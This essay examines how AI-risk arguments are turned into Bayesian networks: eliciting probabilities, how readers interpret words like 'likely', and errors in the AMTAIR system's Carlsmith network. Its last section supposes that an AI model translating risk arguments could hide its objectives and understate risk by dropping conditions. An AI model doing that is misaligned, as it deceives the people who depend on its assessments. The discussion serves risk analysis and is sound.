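Suppose an essay argues that a company will probably release an unsafe AI system because companies are racing, regulators are weak, the system's faults are hard to see and no serious accident has happened yet. That argument covers only one row of the table, the one in which all four conditions hold. The table has 15 other rows, and each needs its own probability. In one of them, companies are racing and the faults are hard to see, but regulators are strict and a serious accident has happened. The author has probably never thought about how likely the release is in that case.

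The problem is larger for a whole network. The chapter *AMTAIR* in Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis describes a version of Carlsmith's argument that Meyer's system extracted from Carlsmith's report. It has 23 nodes and 29 arrows. If every node is either true or false, the tables need at least 59 numbers, and more if the arrows aren't spread as evenly as possible.

### Who fills the gaps

The modeller can ask the author for probabilities. The answers will be the author's own, but the author will form many of them during the interview, and different questions might have led to different answers.

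Asking other experts is common in fields with little data. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 networks for environmental risk assessment, of which 18 relied on expert judgement alone and 41 combined it with data. They also describe formal procedures for collecting these judgements, including the IDEA protocol, in which each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate, the group discusses the evidence, the experts revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends such structured elicitation for AI, along with checks on how well the experts' probabilities match outcomes. These procedures are slow even for a few questions, and a table filled this way represents the panel's views rather than those of the person who wrote the original essay.

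Meyer's system can also get probabilities from a language model, and it fills in missing entries by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the least committal probabilities that fit what is already known. If the text gives no information about a true-or-false row, the system enters 50%. *AMTAIR* describes the resulting estimates as conservative, but they can easily overstate the risk. Suppose the essay about unsafe releases gives a 90% probability when all four conditions hold, and each condition independently has a 50% chance, so that all four hold one time in sixteen. With 50% in the other 15 rows, the overall probability of a release is 52.5%, and the essay's own figure accounts for less than 6 percentage points of it. An author who thinks a release very unlikely unless all four conditions hold might have put 5% in those rows, which would make the total 10.3%.

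The 52.5% mostly reflects a default setting, though readers would take it for the author's opinion. A modeller can reduce this confusion by marking whether each entry comes from the text, from a conversation with the author or from somebody else.

### What readers think "likely" means

Where the text does address a row, it usually gives the probability in words. The best evidence on how people convert such words into numbers comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words official meanings. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them slightly altered, and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.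 Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the official table, and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with a range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

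Individual answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the official ranges cut the share of best estimates that fell outside them from 53% to 41%. Giving people the official table to consult helped only a little.

Phrases for low probabilities matter most for catastrophes, and readers did worst on "very unlikely". Some of that error may come from the wording of the test sentences, because three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, which readers may have lost track of. But a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), also found that readers' estimates were too close to 50%, using 25 samples from 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives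 the number of responses as almost 11,000 and reports that every sample read the statements as less extreme than the IPCC intended.

Experts in the same field also differ in what they mean by "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less. One thought that if triggering an avalanche was "likely", 8 slopes out of 100 would slide. This is possibly because forecasters already consider a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. Researchers who worry about AI may use "likely" in a similar way, since a 10% chance of human extinction would be very high by the standards of most risks.

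Official definitions disagree too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. However, in *Verbal probabilities*, people who saw phrases without context gave answers that matched the guidelines of American intelligence agencies reasonably well, although "likely" and "unlikely" were among the weaker matches. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews which found that each person tends to interpret a word fairly consistently over time, but that interpretations differ between people. A single translator may therefore produce a consistent table whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

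Small differences in how modellers interpret a word grow when they multiply probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 90%. If an essay describes four successive stages as "likely", two modellers who both follow that definition could put the probability of the whole chain at 19% or 66%, depending on which end of the range they use.

The effect of reading a phrase differently also depends on what the network is used for. Meyer's version of the sprinkler example turns "when it rains, we usually don't run the sprinkler" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain. Someone else might read "usually don't" as a 20% chance. That would raise the probability of wet grass only from 45% to 46%, but it would raise the probability of rain, given that the sprinkler is on, from 0.6% to 11%.

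"May" is harder still to turn into a probability, because it can mean only that something is possible. Meyer suggests that reasonable readers might assign 40 to 70% to a statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", but this is a supposition. A reader who takes "may" to mean "it has not been ruled out" could just as reasonably choose 2%, or decline to give a number.

Words like "likely" are even harder to interpret when the event they describe is also vague. The volunteers in the 2009 experiment gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a rise in the temperature of "the most extreme" days and nights than when it described a specific change in sea level. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define an event precisely before giving it a probability.

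### Two readers of one paper

Meyer ran a small test of how closely people agree when they turn the same AI risk argument into a network. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, worked separately and by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day and near-future AI might add to existential risks. Each took four to six hours.

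*AMTAIR* reports that the two readers agreed almost perfectly on the main structure. Both included nodes for misaligned AI, nuclear conflict, biological risks and environmental catastrophe, and found the same four mechanisms, including arms races between states and damage to political decision-making. They agreed much less on the conditional probabilities, which differed by as much as 30 percentage points for some entries, such as the chance of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decision-making.

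This fits the experiments on climate reports, but two readers and one paper are too few to show how much translators usually differ. Meyer gives no agreement statistic for the arrows or the probabilities. The 30-point difference is the largest, and the typical one could be 5 points or 25. The agreement on structure may be partly due to the choice of paper, which Meyer picked partly because it explicitly discusses its risk factors and their connections. An essay built on analogies and asides would be a harder test.

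The comparison also mixes two kinds of disagreement. Readers may have interpreted any verbal estimate in the paper differently. But if the paper gives no estimate, they had to rely on their own opinions about nuclear war, which differ regardless of what they read. A better test would ask readers to mark each number as either their interpretation of a sentence or their own guess.

The effect of a disputed entry depends partly on how likely its row is to apply. A 30-point difference in the entry changes the node's overall probability by 15 points if the row has a 50% chance of applying, but by only 0.6 points if it has a 2% chance.

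### Noisy-OR and ranked nodes

Modellers can avoid most of the questions by assuming that the causes combine according to a simple rule. The best-known rule, noisy-OR, treats each cause as something that might produce the effect on its own. The effect fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here q₁ is the chance that the first cause produces the effect, q₂ is the chance that the second does, and so on, and b is the chance that the effect happens without any of them. The formula includes one factor for each cause that is present.

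In the earlier example, an expert gives the release of an unsafe system a 10% probability if none of the listed causes is present, 70% if companies are racing, 70% if managers underestimate the danger and 40% if investors are pressing for revenue, each with the other two causes absent. With racing alone, the chance of no release is 30%, which must equal 0.9 × (1 − q), so 1 − q, the probability that racing fails to produce a release, is one third. The corresponding probability is also one third for managers' underestimating the danger, and two thirds for investors' pressure. The rule then uses these values to fill in the other rows.

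| Causes present | Probability of release | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Expert |
| Racing | 70% | Expert |
| Managers underestimate the danger | 70% | Expert |
| Investors' pressure | 40% | Expert |
| Racing and managers | 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 90% | Rule |
| Racing and investors | 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 80% | Rule |
| Managers and investors | 80% | Rule |
| All three | 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 93% | Rule |

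The reduction is modest with three causes, but with ten the expert would give 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The questions are also easier, because each one concerns a single cause.

In return, the expert has to accept that the causes work through separate mechanisms that fail independently. But racing and investors' pressure might both work by wearing down the same cautious chief executive. Someone who can resist one can probably resist the other, and 80% would then be too high. The rule also assumes that adding a cause never makes the effect less likely, which excludes factors that do, such as public hostility or an agreement between rivals.

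Noisy-OR works badly when causes have an effect only in combination, and this is its most serious problem for AI risk arguments. Suppose weak regulation leads to a release only when companies are also racing. Each factor alone leaves the probability at 10%, so noisy-OR keeps it at 10% when both are present, even if the expert believes it is 70%. Drury and colleagues describe a "simple AND" model for such cases. It needs only two numbers, one for when all the necessary causes are present (here 70%) and one for every other case (10%). This saves the expert from estimating most of the rows, but somebody has to decide whether all the causes are needed or each can act alone, and choosing wrongly can do more damage than a poor estimate in one row.

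Drury and colleagues measured how much accuracy such simplifications lose. They started with a network of heart-disease risks based on about 205,000 health records, and approximated its 24-row table for the probability that a person has anxiety in several ways. A model from the wider family that includes noisy-OR used nine numbers and missed the true entries by an average of 2.3 percentage points. One that combined all the causes into a single yes-or-no condition used two numbers and missed by 5.3 points. Combining two of the causes into an intermediate node used eight numbers and missed by 2.1 points.

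These errors are small partly because many of the true probabilities were close to zero. They are also the best possible results, since a computer chose each approximation by comparing it with the correct table. An expert on AI catastrophe has no such table, so would not find out if the rule fit poorly.

Ranked nodes suit variables with ordered states such as low, medium and high. The expert gives each parent a weight and says how much the result varies around the parents' weighted average. Suppose the quality of government oversight depends on the regulator's skill (weight 3) and the developer's openness (weight 1). On a scale from 0 to 1, let low, medium and high be equal thirds with midpoints of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. A highly skilled regulator facing a secretive developer gives an average of (3 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6) ÷ 4 = 0.67. If oversight follows a bell curve centered on that value, with a standard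 deviation of 0.2 and cut off at 0 and 1, it has a 5% chance of being low and is otherwise equally likely to be medium or high. A full table would need 18 numbers, while this method needs two weights and a standard deviation.

Averaging allows strength in one parent to make up for weakness in another. That may be wrong here, because a skilled regulator who cannot inspect the developer's systems may achieve nothing. The modeller can use the lower of the two values instead, but this is also a claim about how the world works, and the modeller should ask the expert about it as directly as about any probability.

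### False precision

A completed table contains dozens of exact figures, and critics object that nobody knows enough to justify them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case against the estimates quoted in political debates. The essay accepts forecasting as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, but objects to governments imposing costly restrictions, for example on the open release of AI models, based on numbers that reasonable people can reject. Breaking one doubtful number into 59 table entries does not answer that objection, and may make the result look more like a measurement.

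Meyer offers several replies in the chapter *Discussion*. The modeller can give ranges, state each result as conditional on the model's assumptions, and check which numbers affect the conclusion, since it may be enough to know whether a probability is closer to 10% or 90%. Meyer also argues that experts who call something "highly likely" are already reasoning with probabilities, and that formalising only makes these explicit. This last reply assumes that the experts had definite probabilities in mind. An expert may be confident that the danger is serious without having a view on whether its probability is 15% or 40%, and would then have to invent a number to fill the table.

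Giving a range is more honest, and readers notice it. When Budescu's team printed a narrower range beside "likely" in the 2009 experiment, the range that volunteers thought consistent with the word also narrowed, from a median width of 32 percentage points to 19. The team recommends matching the precision of a statement to that of the evidence.

Imprecise probabilities are one way to carry ranges through a whole network. Each is a set of values, such as everything from 40 to 80%, with no claim that the middle is more plausible than the ends. If three stages must all happen and each has a conditional probability in that range, the probability that all three happen is between 6.4 and 51.2%. If a safety rule is justified whenever the risk exceeds 5%, every value in the range supports it. If the rule is justified only above 20%, the range does not settle whether to adopt it. Critics of false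 precision should welcome that result, but a government still has to decide, and each further uncertain stage increases the ratio between the highest and lowest values.

Philosophers distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies this distinction to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Grossi also argues that indifference about each way to survive implies a higher risk than it first seems to, because the ways are related.

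### A distribution over guesses

A modeller can instead attach a distribution to each uncertain probability, treating some values as more plausible than others. The health economist Froolow did this for the same Future Fund competition that Pilditch entered. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each stage in a chain based on Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each question, a program picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the picked answers together, and it repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

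About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that the risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high.

This lopsided shape comes from multiplication. Suppose three stages must all happen, and people's answers for each are 10, 50 and 90% in equal numbers. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 19 give an overall probability below 12.5%, and the median is 4.5%. A single answer of 10% limits the overall probability to 8.1%, even if the other two are 90%. But the average across the 27 combinations is 12.5%, the same as multiplying three averages of 50%, so drawing the answers independently spreads out the results without changing the average.

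Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% the survey gave without this sampling. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying the odds of all 5,000 results together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting that back to a probability. Low results pull this kind of average down strongly. The ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%, six times as high.

Readers of the essay argued about which average to use. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a person deciding whether to accept a bet should treat it as 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions, and Froolow thought the survey was closer to that case. He also thought the argument about averages missed the point, which was to look at the whole distribution. For a decision that depends only on the overall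 probability, though, the ordinary average is the right summary if the distribution represents the decision maker's own uncertainty.

The sampling also creates combinations of answers that nobody believes. One run might take a pessimist's answer on whether alignment is hard and an optimist's on whether people could contain a hostile AI. Froolow acknowledged that the method fails if the answers are correlated. In the three-stage example, if each person gives the same answer at every stage, the average total is 28.5% instead of 12.5%.

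The 5,000 runs contain no more evidence than the 42 sets of answers that went into them. The spread measures how much the respondents disagree. If they all share a mistake, perhaps because they read the same forums, the distribution can be narrow and wrong. Unlike a single average, though, it shows which questions divide people. Self-described experts put the chance that humanity would fail to control a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. This gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals.

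Froolow compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder explains that the risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. If there is an 18% chance that it was the bad electrician, the overall risk is still about 10%, but the buyer now knows to find out who did the wiring. In a network, the electrician would be a node with an arrow to the fire. The survey results do not include a fact like this that would explain the disagreement about controlling AI. To find one, the modeller would have to ask the respondents for their reasons.

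## Letting language models do the translation

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that translating arguments by hand, as MTAIR did, took 200 to 400 hours of expert time per model, including consultation, elicitation and checking. New arguments about AI appear much faster than experts can translate them this way. Meyer built AMTAIR to have a language model do most of the reading and estimating, and published enough detail for readers to check the results with a calculator.

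### From text to network

In AMTAIR, a language model first writes down the claims in a text and what causes what, then supplies probabilities. Meyer settled on this two-stage design after an early attempt in which about half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no visible connection to the source, and different runs produced different structures.

The first stage produces an indented outline, with the final outcome at the top and its causes below. The notation comes from ArgDown, a format for mapping arguments, in which an indented line can support the line above it. AMTAIR uses indentation to show causes instead. For the sprinkler example, wet grass is at the top, rain and the sprinkler are below it, and rain appears again below the sprinkler. A program merges the mentions of rain into one node.

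In the first prompt, Meyer tells the model to keep the author's terms and to set out the causal picture already in the text, without judging or improving it. The model must include any feedback loops the author describes but also produce a diagram without loops. The prompt gives no method for doing both, such as repeating nodes for successive time periods.

An ordinary program then turns the outline into questions. For the sprinkler, the questions are how likely it is to be running overall, if it rains, and if it does not rain. In the second stage, a language model answers these questions and adds its answers to the outline, in a format that Meyer calls BayesDown. The program puts the answers into tables and draws a network that users can rearrange and click on. Only the language model's output varies between runs.

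Separating the stages lets a person correct the outline before anyone attaches numbers to it. *AMTAIR* reports that some researchers used the outlines without probabilities.

The chapter illustrates the first stage with a short passage. It says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably lead to rapid self-improvement, which could produce systems that seek power, and that "without solved alignment" their behaviour threatens humanity. The resulting outline has four claims in a row (AGI development, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk) but omits the condition about alignment.

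In the same example, the probability of existential catastrophe given power-seeking is 65%. Without an alignment node, that figure has to average over futures where researchers solve alignment and futures where they don't. Suppose power-seeking always leads to catastrophe if alignment is unsolved and never does if it is solved. The 65% then implies a 35% chance of a solution. Anyone who learned that researchers had found one should lower the 65% to zero, but this network has no node for entering that information.

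The word "without" in this passage states a condition, as "unless" would, and a translator looking for phrases such as "leads to" can easily miss it. Meyer lists complicated conditional sentences and unstated assumptions among the system's weak points. The passage is only an illustration, though, and AMTAIR's network for Carlsmith's report does have a node for the difficulty of alignment.

### What was tested and what was expected

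The main demonstration is a network of Carlsmith's argument. *AMTAIR* describes it as having 23 nodes, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions. The network includes much that his six premises omit. Three nodes represent the properties that define an APS system, and three more represent reasons alignment might be hard. Others cover competition between developers, deception by AI systems, warning shots and how quickly capabilities grow. The network also has entries for cases in which a premise fails, such as companies deploying dangerous systems despite weak incentives.

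*AMTAIR* says that the system processed a paper in under two minutes, while two human readers took four to six hours each, which would make the system 120 to 180 times faster. But *Bucknall Case Study*, the thesis appendix about the same paper, says only that the extraction "would" take under two minutes. It also predicts which parts the system would probably get right, so it is unclear whether Meyer timed a real run.

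Even if the time is accurate, it doesn't include checking. The Carlsmith network's tables contain 44 probabilities, not counting entries that are 0 or 100% by definition. At three minutes each, comparing them with the original report would take a person more than two hours.

The thesis's statements about accuracy are similarly mixed, with some describing results and others describing what Meyer expected a future test to find.

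| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two human readers largely agreed on structure and much less on probabilities | A comparison that Meyer arranged, on one paper |
| AMTAIR can represent Carlsmith's argument with 23 nodes | The thesis prints the network |
| AMTAIR's probabilities fall within the range of human interpretations | Stated without a count or a measure of agreement |
| AMTAIR gets 70–80% of the structure right | A level at which Meyer thinks it would be useful, not a score |
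| Networks of different experts' views would share much of their structure | A theoretical expectation |

*Conclusion*, the thesis's last chapter, calls the validation preliminary and says that people should review the output before using it for important decisions.

In the proper test Meyer also describes, five to ten experts would each build a network from the same text, then discuss their differences to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. The tester would check what share of the experts' nodes AMTAIR's network includes, how many changes are needed to turn one diagram into the other, how similar the probabilities are, and whether the networks support the same policy.

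A single accuracy score can be misleading. Suppose the experts agree on 22 arrows, and the system draws 20, of which 16 are correct. 80% of its arrows are right (its precision), and it has found 73% of the experts' arrows (its recall). In the Carlsmith network, the path from "APS systems are very useful" to "existential catastrophe" contains six arrows. If the system has an 80% chance of finding each arrow, independently of the others, it has only a 26% chance of finding the whole path. But it might miss several arrows at the edge of the diagram without affecting the answer. Comparing the system's conclusions with the experts' is therefore at least as important as counting arrows.

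Readers cannot easily run such a test on the Carlsmith example. Meyer published the program as a notebook, a document that shows code together with its output. The step that should send a paper to a language model stops with an error, because the file name is a placeholder and the software for reading PDFs is missing. The notebook later loads a finished Carlsmith network from an online repository. The thesis reports that the extraction worked, and this error does not prove otherwise. But the notebook does not show which parts of the network came from a language model and which a person edited.

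The notebook uses GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus by default. Newer models have long since surpassed both and would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the text. But several of the problems below come from the questions and the surrounding program, and a better model would not necessarily fix those.

### Checking the Carlsmith network

The finished network gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8% and existential catastrophe a probability of 5%. It also gives catastrophe a 95% probability if disempowerment happens and zero if it does not. These figures are inconsistent, because

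0.208 × 0.95 = 0.198,

so the probability of catastrophe should be about 20%.

Carlsmith's own numbers suggest where the mistake came from. Multiplying the probabilities of his first three premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208, the probability that people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and face a hard alignment problem. The argument doesn't reach disempowerment until two premises later, where the probability is 5.4%. Multiplying that by 0.95 gives Carlsmith's 5.1%.

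Another figure seems to have a similar origin. The network gives misaligned power-seeking a probability of 33.8%, which equals 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65, the product of Carlsmith's first, second and fourth premises. Including the 40% for his third premise would have given 13.5%.

These figures are inconsistent, whatever the missing information is. According to the tables, power-seeking leads to full disempowerment with a probability of 25% if society corrects its mistakes effectively and 60% if it does not. Even if correction always failed, the probability of disempowerment would be 0.338 × 0.60 = 20.3%, still below the listed 20.8%.

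The tables also let us recalculate every node. We start with the nodes that have no parents and average over the rows of each table, working towards the final outcome.

| Node | Listed probability | Probability implied by the tables |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems exist | 65% | 51% |
| Alignment is difficult | 40% | 68% |
| Incentives are strong | 80% | 87% |
| Developers deploy potentially misaligned systems | 70% | 77% |
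| Misaligned power-seeking occurs | 33.8% | 28.2% |
| Society corrects problems effectively | 60% | 54% |
| Humanity is disempowered | 20.8% | 11.6% |
| Existential catastrophe occurs | 5% | 11.1% |

The first row shows how adding stages can lower a probability. Carlsmith gave 65% to the claim that people will be able to build APS systems. The network divides this claim into advanced capability (80%), planning (85%) and strategic awareness (75%), treats the three as independent, and requires all of them, which gives 51%. Keeping the 65% would require raising each probability to about 87% or adding a common cause to the network, since progress on one property probably helps with the others.

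The tables give alignment an 85% probability of being difficult if three specific problems are all present. There is a 42% chance that all three are present, and including the less severe combinations, the overall probability of difficulty is 68%. The person or model that filled in these rows was much more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith, whose 40% estimate still appears beside the node.

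We can now compare the two arguments stage by stage. Each product below multiplies the probability of APS systems, of harmful power-seeking given APS systems, of disempowerment given such power-seeking, and of catastrophe given disempowerment:

Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.208 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

AMTAIR's tables: 0.51 × 0.553 × 0.412 × 0.95 ≈ 11%

The last two stages are nearly the same in both. The difference comes mostly from the second stage, where AMTAIR's 55% is more than twice Carlsmith's 21%. Replacing the calculated 68% for difficult alignment with the listed 40% would lower the total to 8.2%, so this node accounts for only part of the gap.

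Someone could therefore take three answers from this network: 5% from the label on the catastrophe node, 11% from the tables, or 20% from the label on the disempowerment node. The 5% matches Carlsmith's conclusion, but that isn't evidence that the translation is faithful, because the tables don't produce that number.

### The source of the errors

The program makes such contradictions likely because it requires an overall probability for every node, including those whose probability already follows from their parents. A language model that answers more than 100 questions is unlikely to get these figures right unless it calculates them.

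Asking for the same quantity twice can be useful if somebody compares the answers. If an expert gave 40% for difficult alignment and then filled in a table that implied 68%, the modeller could ask which figure the expert believed. AMTAIR needs a program that calculates the implied figure and flags the difference. *AMTAIR* describes a weaker consistency check, which requires only that a node's probabilities add up to 100%. The 5% for catastrophe and 95% for no catastrophe pass this check, as do the 20.8% and 79.2% for disempowerment.

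The printed questions also include one about how likely catastrophe is overall, but none about how likely it is if humanity is disempowered, which is Carlsmith's sixth premise. The line for disempowerment is not indented in the outline, so the program probably did not treat it as a cause. The finished network still contains Carlsmith's 95% for this premise, so that number did not come from the printed questions.

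Even in the sprinkler example, the table in *AMTAIR* swaps two overall probabilities. It lists 32.2% for wet grass and 44.838% for the sprinkler, but the sprinkler's probability is 32.2% (0.002 + 0.320).

Swapping them back still doesn't reproduce the 44.838% figure for wet grass, because the table implies 45.318%. The 44.838% comes from another version of the example in the notebook, where the grass is never wet without rain or a running sprinkler. Changing that probability from zero to 1% adds 0.48 percentage points, but the overall figure stayed at 44.838%.

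The summary of Carlsmith's argument in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* contains a different mistake. It lists his six probabilities in a different order and also changes one 40% to 50%, which makes their product 6.4% instead of the stated 5%.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Thesis, main text | 80% | 95% | 40% | 65% | 50% | 65% | 6.4% |
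| Thesis, footnotes | 65% | 40% | 70% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |

The footnotes contain a third version, which leaves out the premise about strong incentives and adds a 70% chance that people deploy misaligned systems. According to a footnote, Carlsmith's paper has several versions, and the thesis mainly follows the one the MTAIR team used. This may explain some of the differences, but neither list in the thesis multiplies to 5.1%.

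Checking the product alone would not have caught the reordering. If the 50% had been 40%, the product would have been exactly right even though several numbers were attached to the wrong claims. A person has to compare each claim with the original text to find that kind of error.

### What readers see in the diagram

All these errors were easy to check once the numbers were in one place. If someone writes that disempowerment is a serious possibility and would almost certainly be a catastrophe, yet that catastrophe is unlikely, a reader can suspect a contradiction but not prove it. If the same claims are given as 20.8%, 95% and 5%, the reader can multiply the first two and see that the probability of catastrophe must be at least 19.8%.

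Yet the contradiction remained in the published thesis. *AMTAIR* prints the three numbers together as an example of how the format preserves Carlsmith's probability judgements. Readers tend to assume that somebody has checked a complete table, and the drawing makes them less likely to check it themselves. The program labels each node with its listed probability and doesn't recalculate it from the tables. A reader sees boxes marked 0.21 and 0.05, and has to click on the second to find the 95% that makes them incompatible.

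The colours may also mislead readers. Nodes with a low probability are red and nodes with a high probability are green, whatever the claim, so a 99% probability of existential catastrophe would appear in bright green.

The arrows also need checking. The thesis reports 29, but the tables in the finished network contain 22 links between parents and children. At least one link points the wrong way. The network treats "barriers to understanding", the difficulty of seeing how advanced AI systems work internally, as an effect of misaligned power-seeking. Systems that nobody understands are harder to align, so the arrow should run from the barriers to the difficulty of alignment.

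This mistake barely matters for someone who uses the barriers as evidence. Learning that they are low reduces the probability of catastrophe from 11% to 5%. But the mistake does matter if governments want to know whether to pay for research that makes AI systems easier to understand. Lowering the barriers through research is an intervention, which removes the only arrow into that node, the one from power-seeking. The probability of catastrophe therefore stays at 11%, and the research looks useless in the network.

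Other faults seem serious but barely change the result. For example, the network gives deception by AI systems a 50% probability whether or not alignment is difficult, although misaligned systems have more reason to deceive. Suppose we add the missing arrow from alignment difficulty to deception, and make deception 70% likely if alignment is difficult and 8% likely if it is not. The overall probability of deception stays at about 50%, and the probability of catastrophe rises only from 11.1% to 11.3%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore recalculate the network after each correction to find out which faults matter.

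### The model's own opinions

Authors rarely give enough numbers to fill a network, so a language model has to supply the rest. According to *AMTAIR*, the system used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. Only one of the 44 probabilities in the tables, the 95%, matches Carlsmith's estimate for the corresponding premise. His 65%, 80% and 40% appear as overall figures for three nodes, but the tables below those nodes contradict them.

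The second prompt makes it hard to tell whether the other 43 numbers reflect Carlsmith's views. As printed, it has places for the questions and the outline but not for the original text, and its instruction is to "estimate" the probabilities. A model given only this prompt cannot check how strongly the author worded a claim. It can use the outline's short descriptions, anything it retained from training, or its own general view of the subject. Carlsmith's report is widely discussed, so a model may well have learned his figures in training, but it could not have learned those in an unpublished essay.

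Language models have something like a general view of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came from a survey of AI researchers, and each model answered it five times at each of its reasoning settings.

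| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. The standard deviation was 3.4 percentage points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for older ones. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the plausible range that models gave. 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

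The 241 answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys, and choices developers made in alignment training, so Kauk does not treat them as independent judgements. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the survey question itself may have been in the training data. The study also used only one English prompt, so different wording might produce different figures.

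The study shows that models have a consistent answer available when the text gives none, but it did not test what they do when they translate somebody else's argument. The 11% that AMTAIR's tables imply is close to Kauk's median of 10%, but this may be a coincidence, because it is only one network and the models were older.

If models do fill gaps with their own views, the networks they build will make experts appear to agree more than they do. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each write about a catastrophe that needs three stages, but each gives a probability only for the first stage.

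| | Stage 1, stated | Stages 2 and 3, each as the author would put it | Author's total | Total if a model enters 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 20% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 80% | 57.6% | 22.5% |

The pessimist's real estimate is 144 times the optimist's, but the estimates from the extracted networks differ only by a factor of nine. Anyone who compared the two diagrams would also conclude that the authors disagree only about the first stage, when they disagree about all three. This would undermine one of the main reasons for extracting networks from many authors, to find out where they differ.

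Human translators also use their own opinions to fill gaps, as the disagreement between Meyer's two readers suggests. But people's opinions differ, so a modeller who employs several translators will at least notice the disagreement. Asking several language models is a weaker check, because they may all fill a gap with much the same number. Asking one model only once is also unreliable. In Kauk's data, only about 54% of the variation between single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from variation between runs.

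A modeller can test whether the numbers come from the source text by running the second stage with and without it. If the model gives 68% for difficult alignment both times, the text probably had no influence on that entry. The modeller can also rewrite the essay to argue that alignment is easy, then check whether the extracted probability falls. A third option is to have the model quote a supporting passage for every number and leave the entry blank if there is none. Blank entries would make AMTAIR's networks less complete, but they would show readers how much of each network came from the author.

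### AI systems as judges of AI risk

Using AI to assess the danger of AI may also be circular. The argument being translated may be that advanced systems could hide their real objectives. If so, the system translating it might be able to do the same, and could understate the risk by dropping a condition or reading a vague word as a lower probability.

This worry makes a reassuring result weaker evidence. Suppose we give a 30% probability to the claim that advanced AI systems tend to be dangerously misaligned. An honest model reports "low risk" with probability 20% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so a report of low risk should reduce our 30% to about 10%. Now suppose that, if the claim is true, there is a 50% chance that the model always reports low risk. The probability of a low-risk report if the claim is true then rises from 20% to 60%, and the same report should reduce our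 30% only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but a report of low risk is weaker evidence of safety whenever misalignment would make a model more likely to give it.

Kauk's results don't suggest that models systematically understate the risk. The models' median estimate was twice the AI researchers', though their mean was lower. More capable models could be better at hiding their views, but the more expensive models gave higher estimates. Neither result rules out deception, since a deceptive model might give the answer people expected in order to appear trustworthy. With current models, bias from developers' decisions about how they should discuss controversial subjects seems more likely, and it could raise or lower their estimates.

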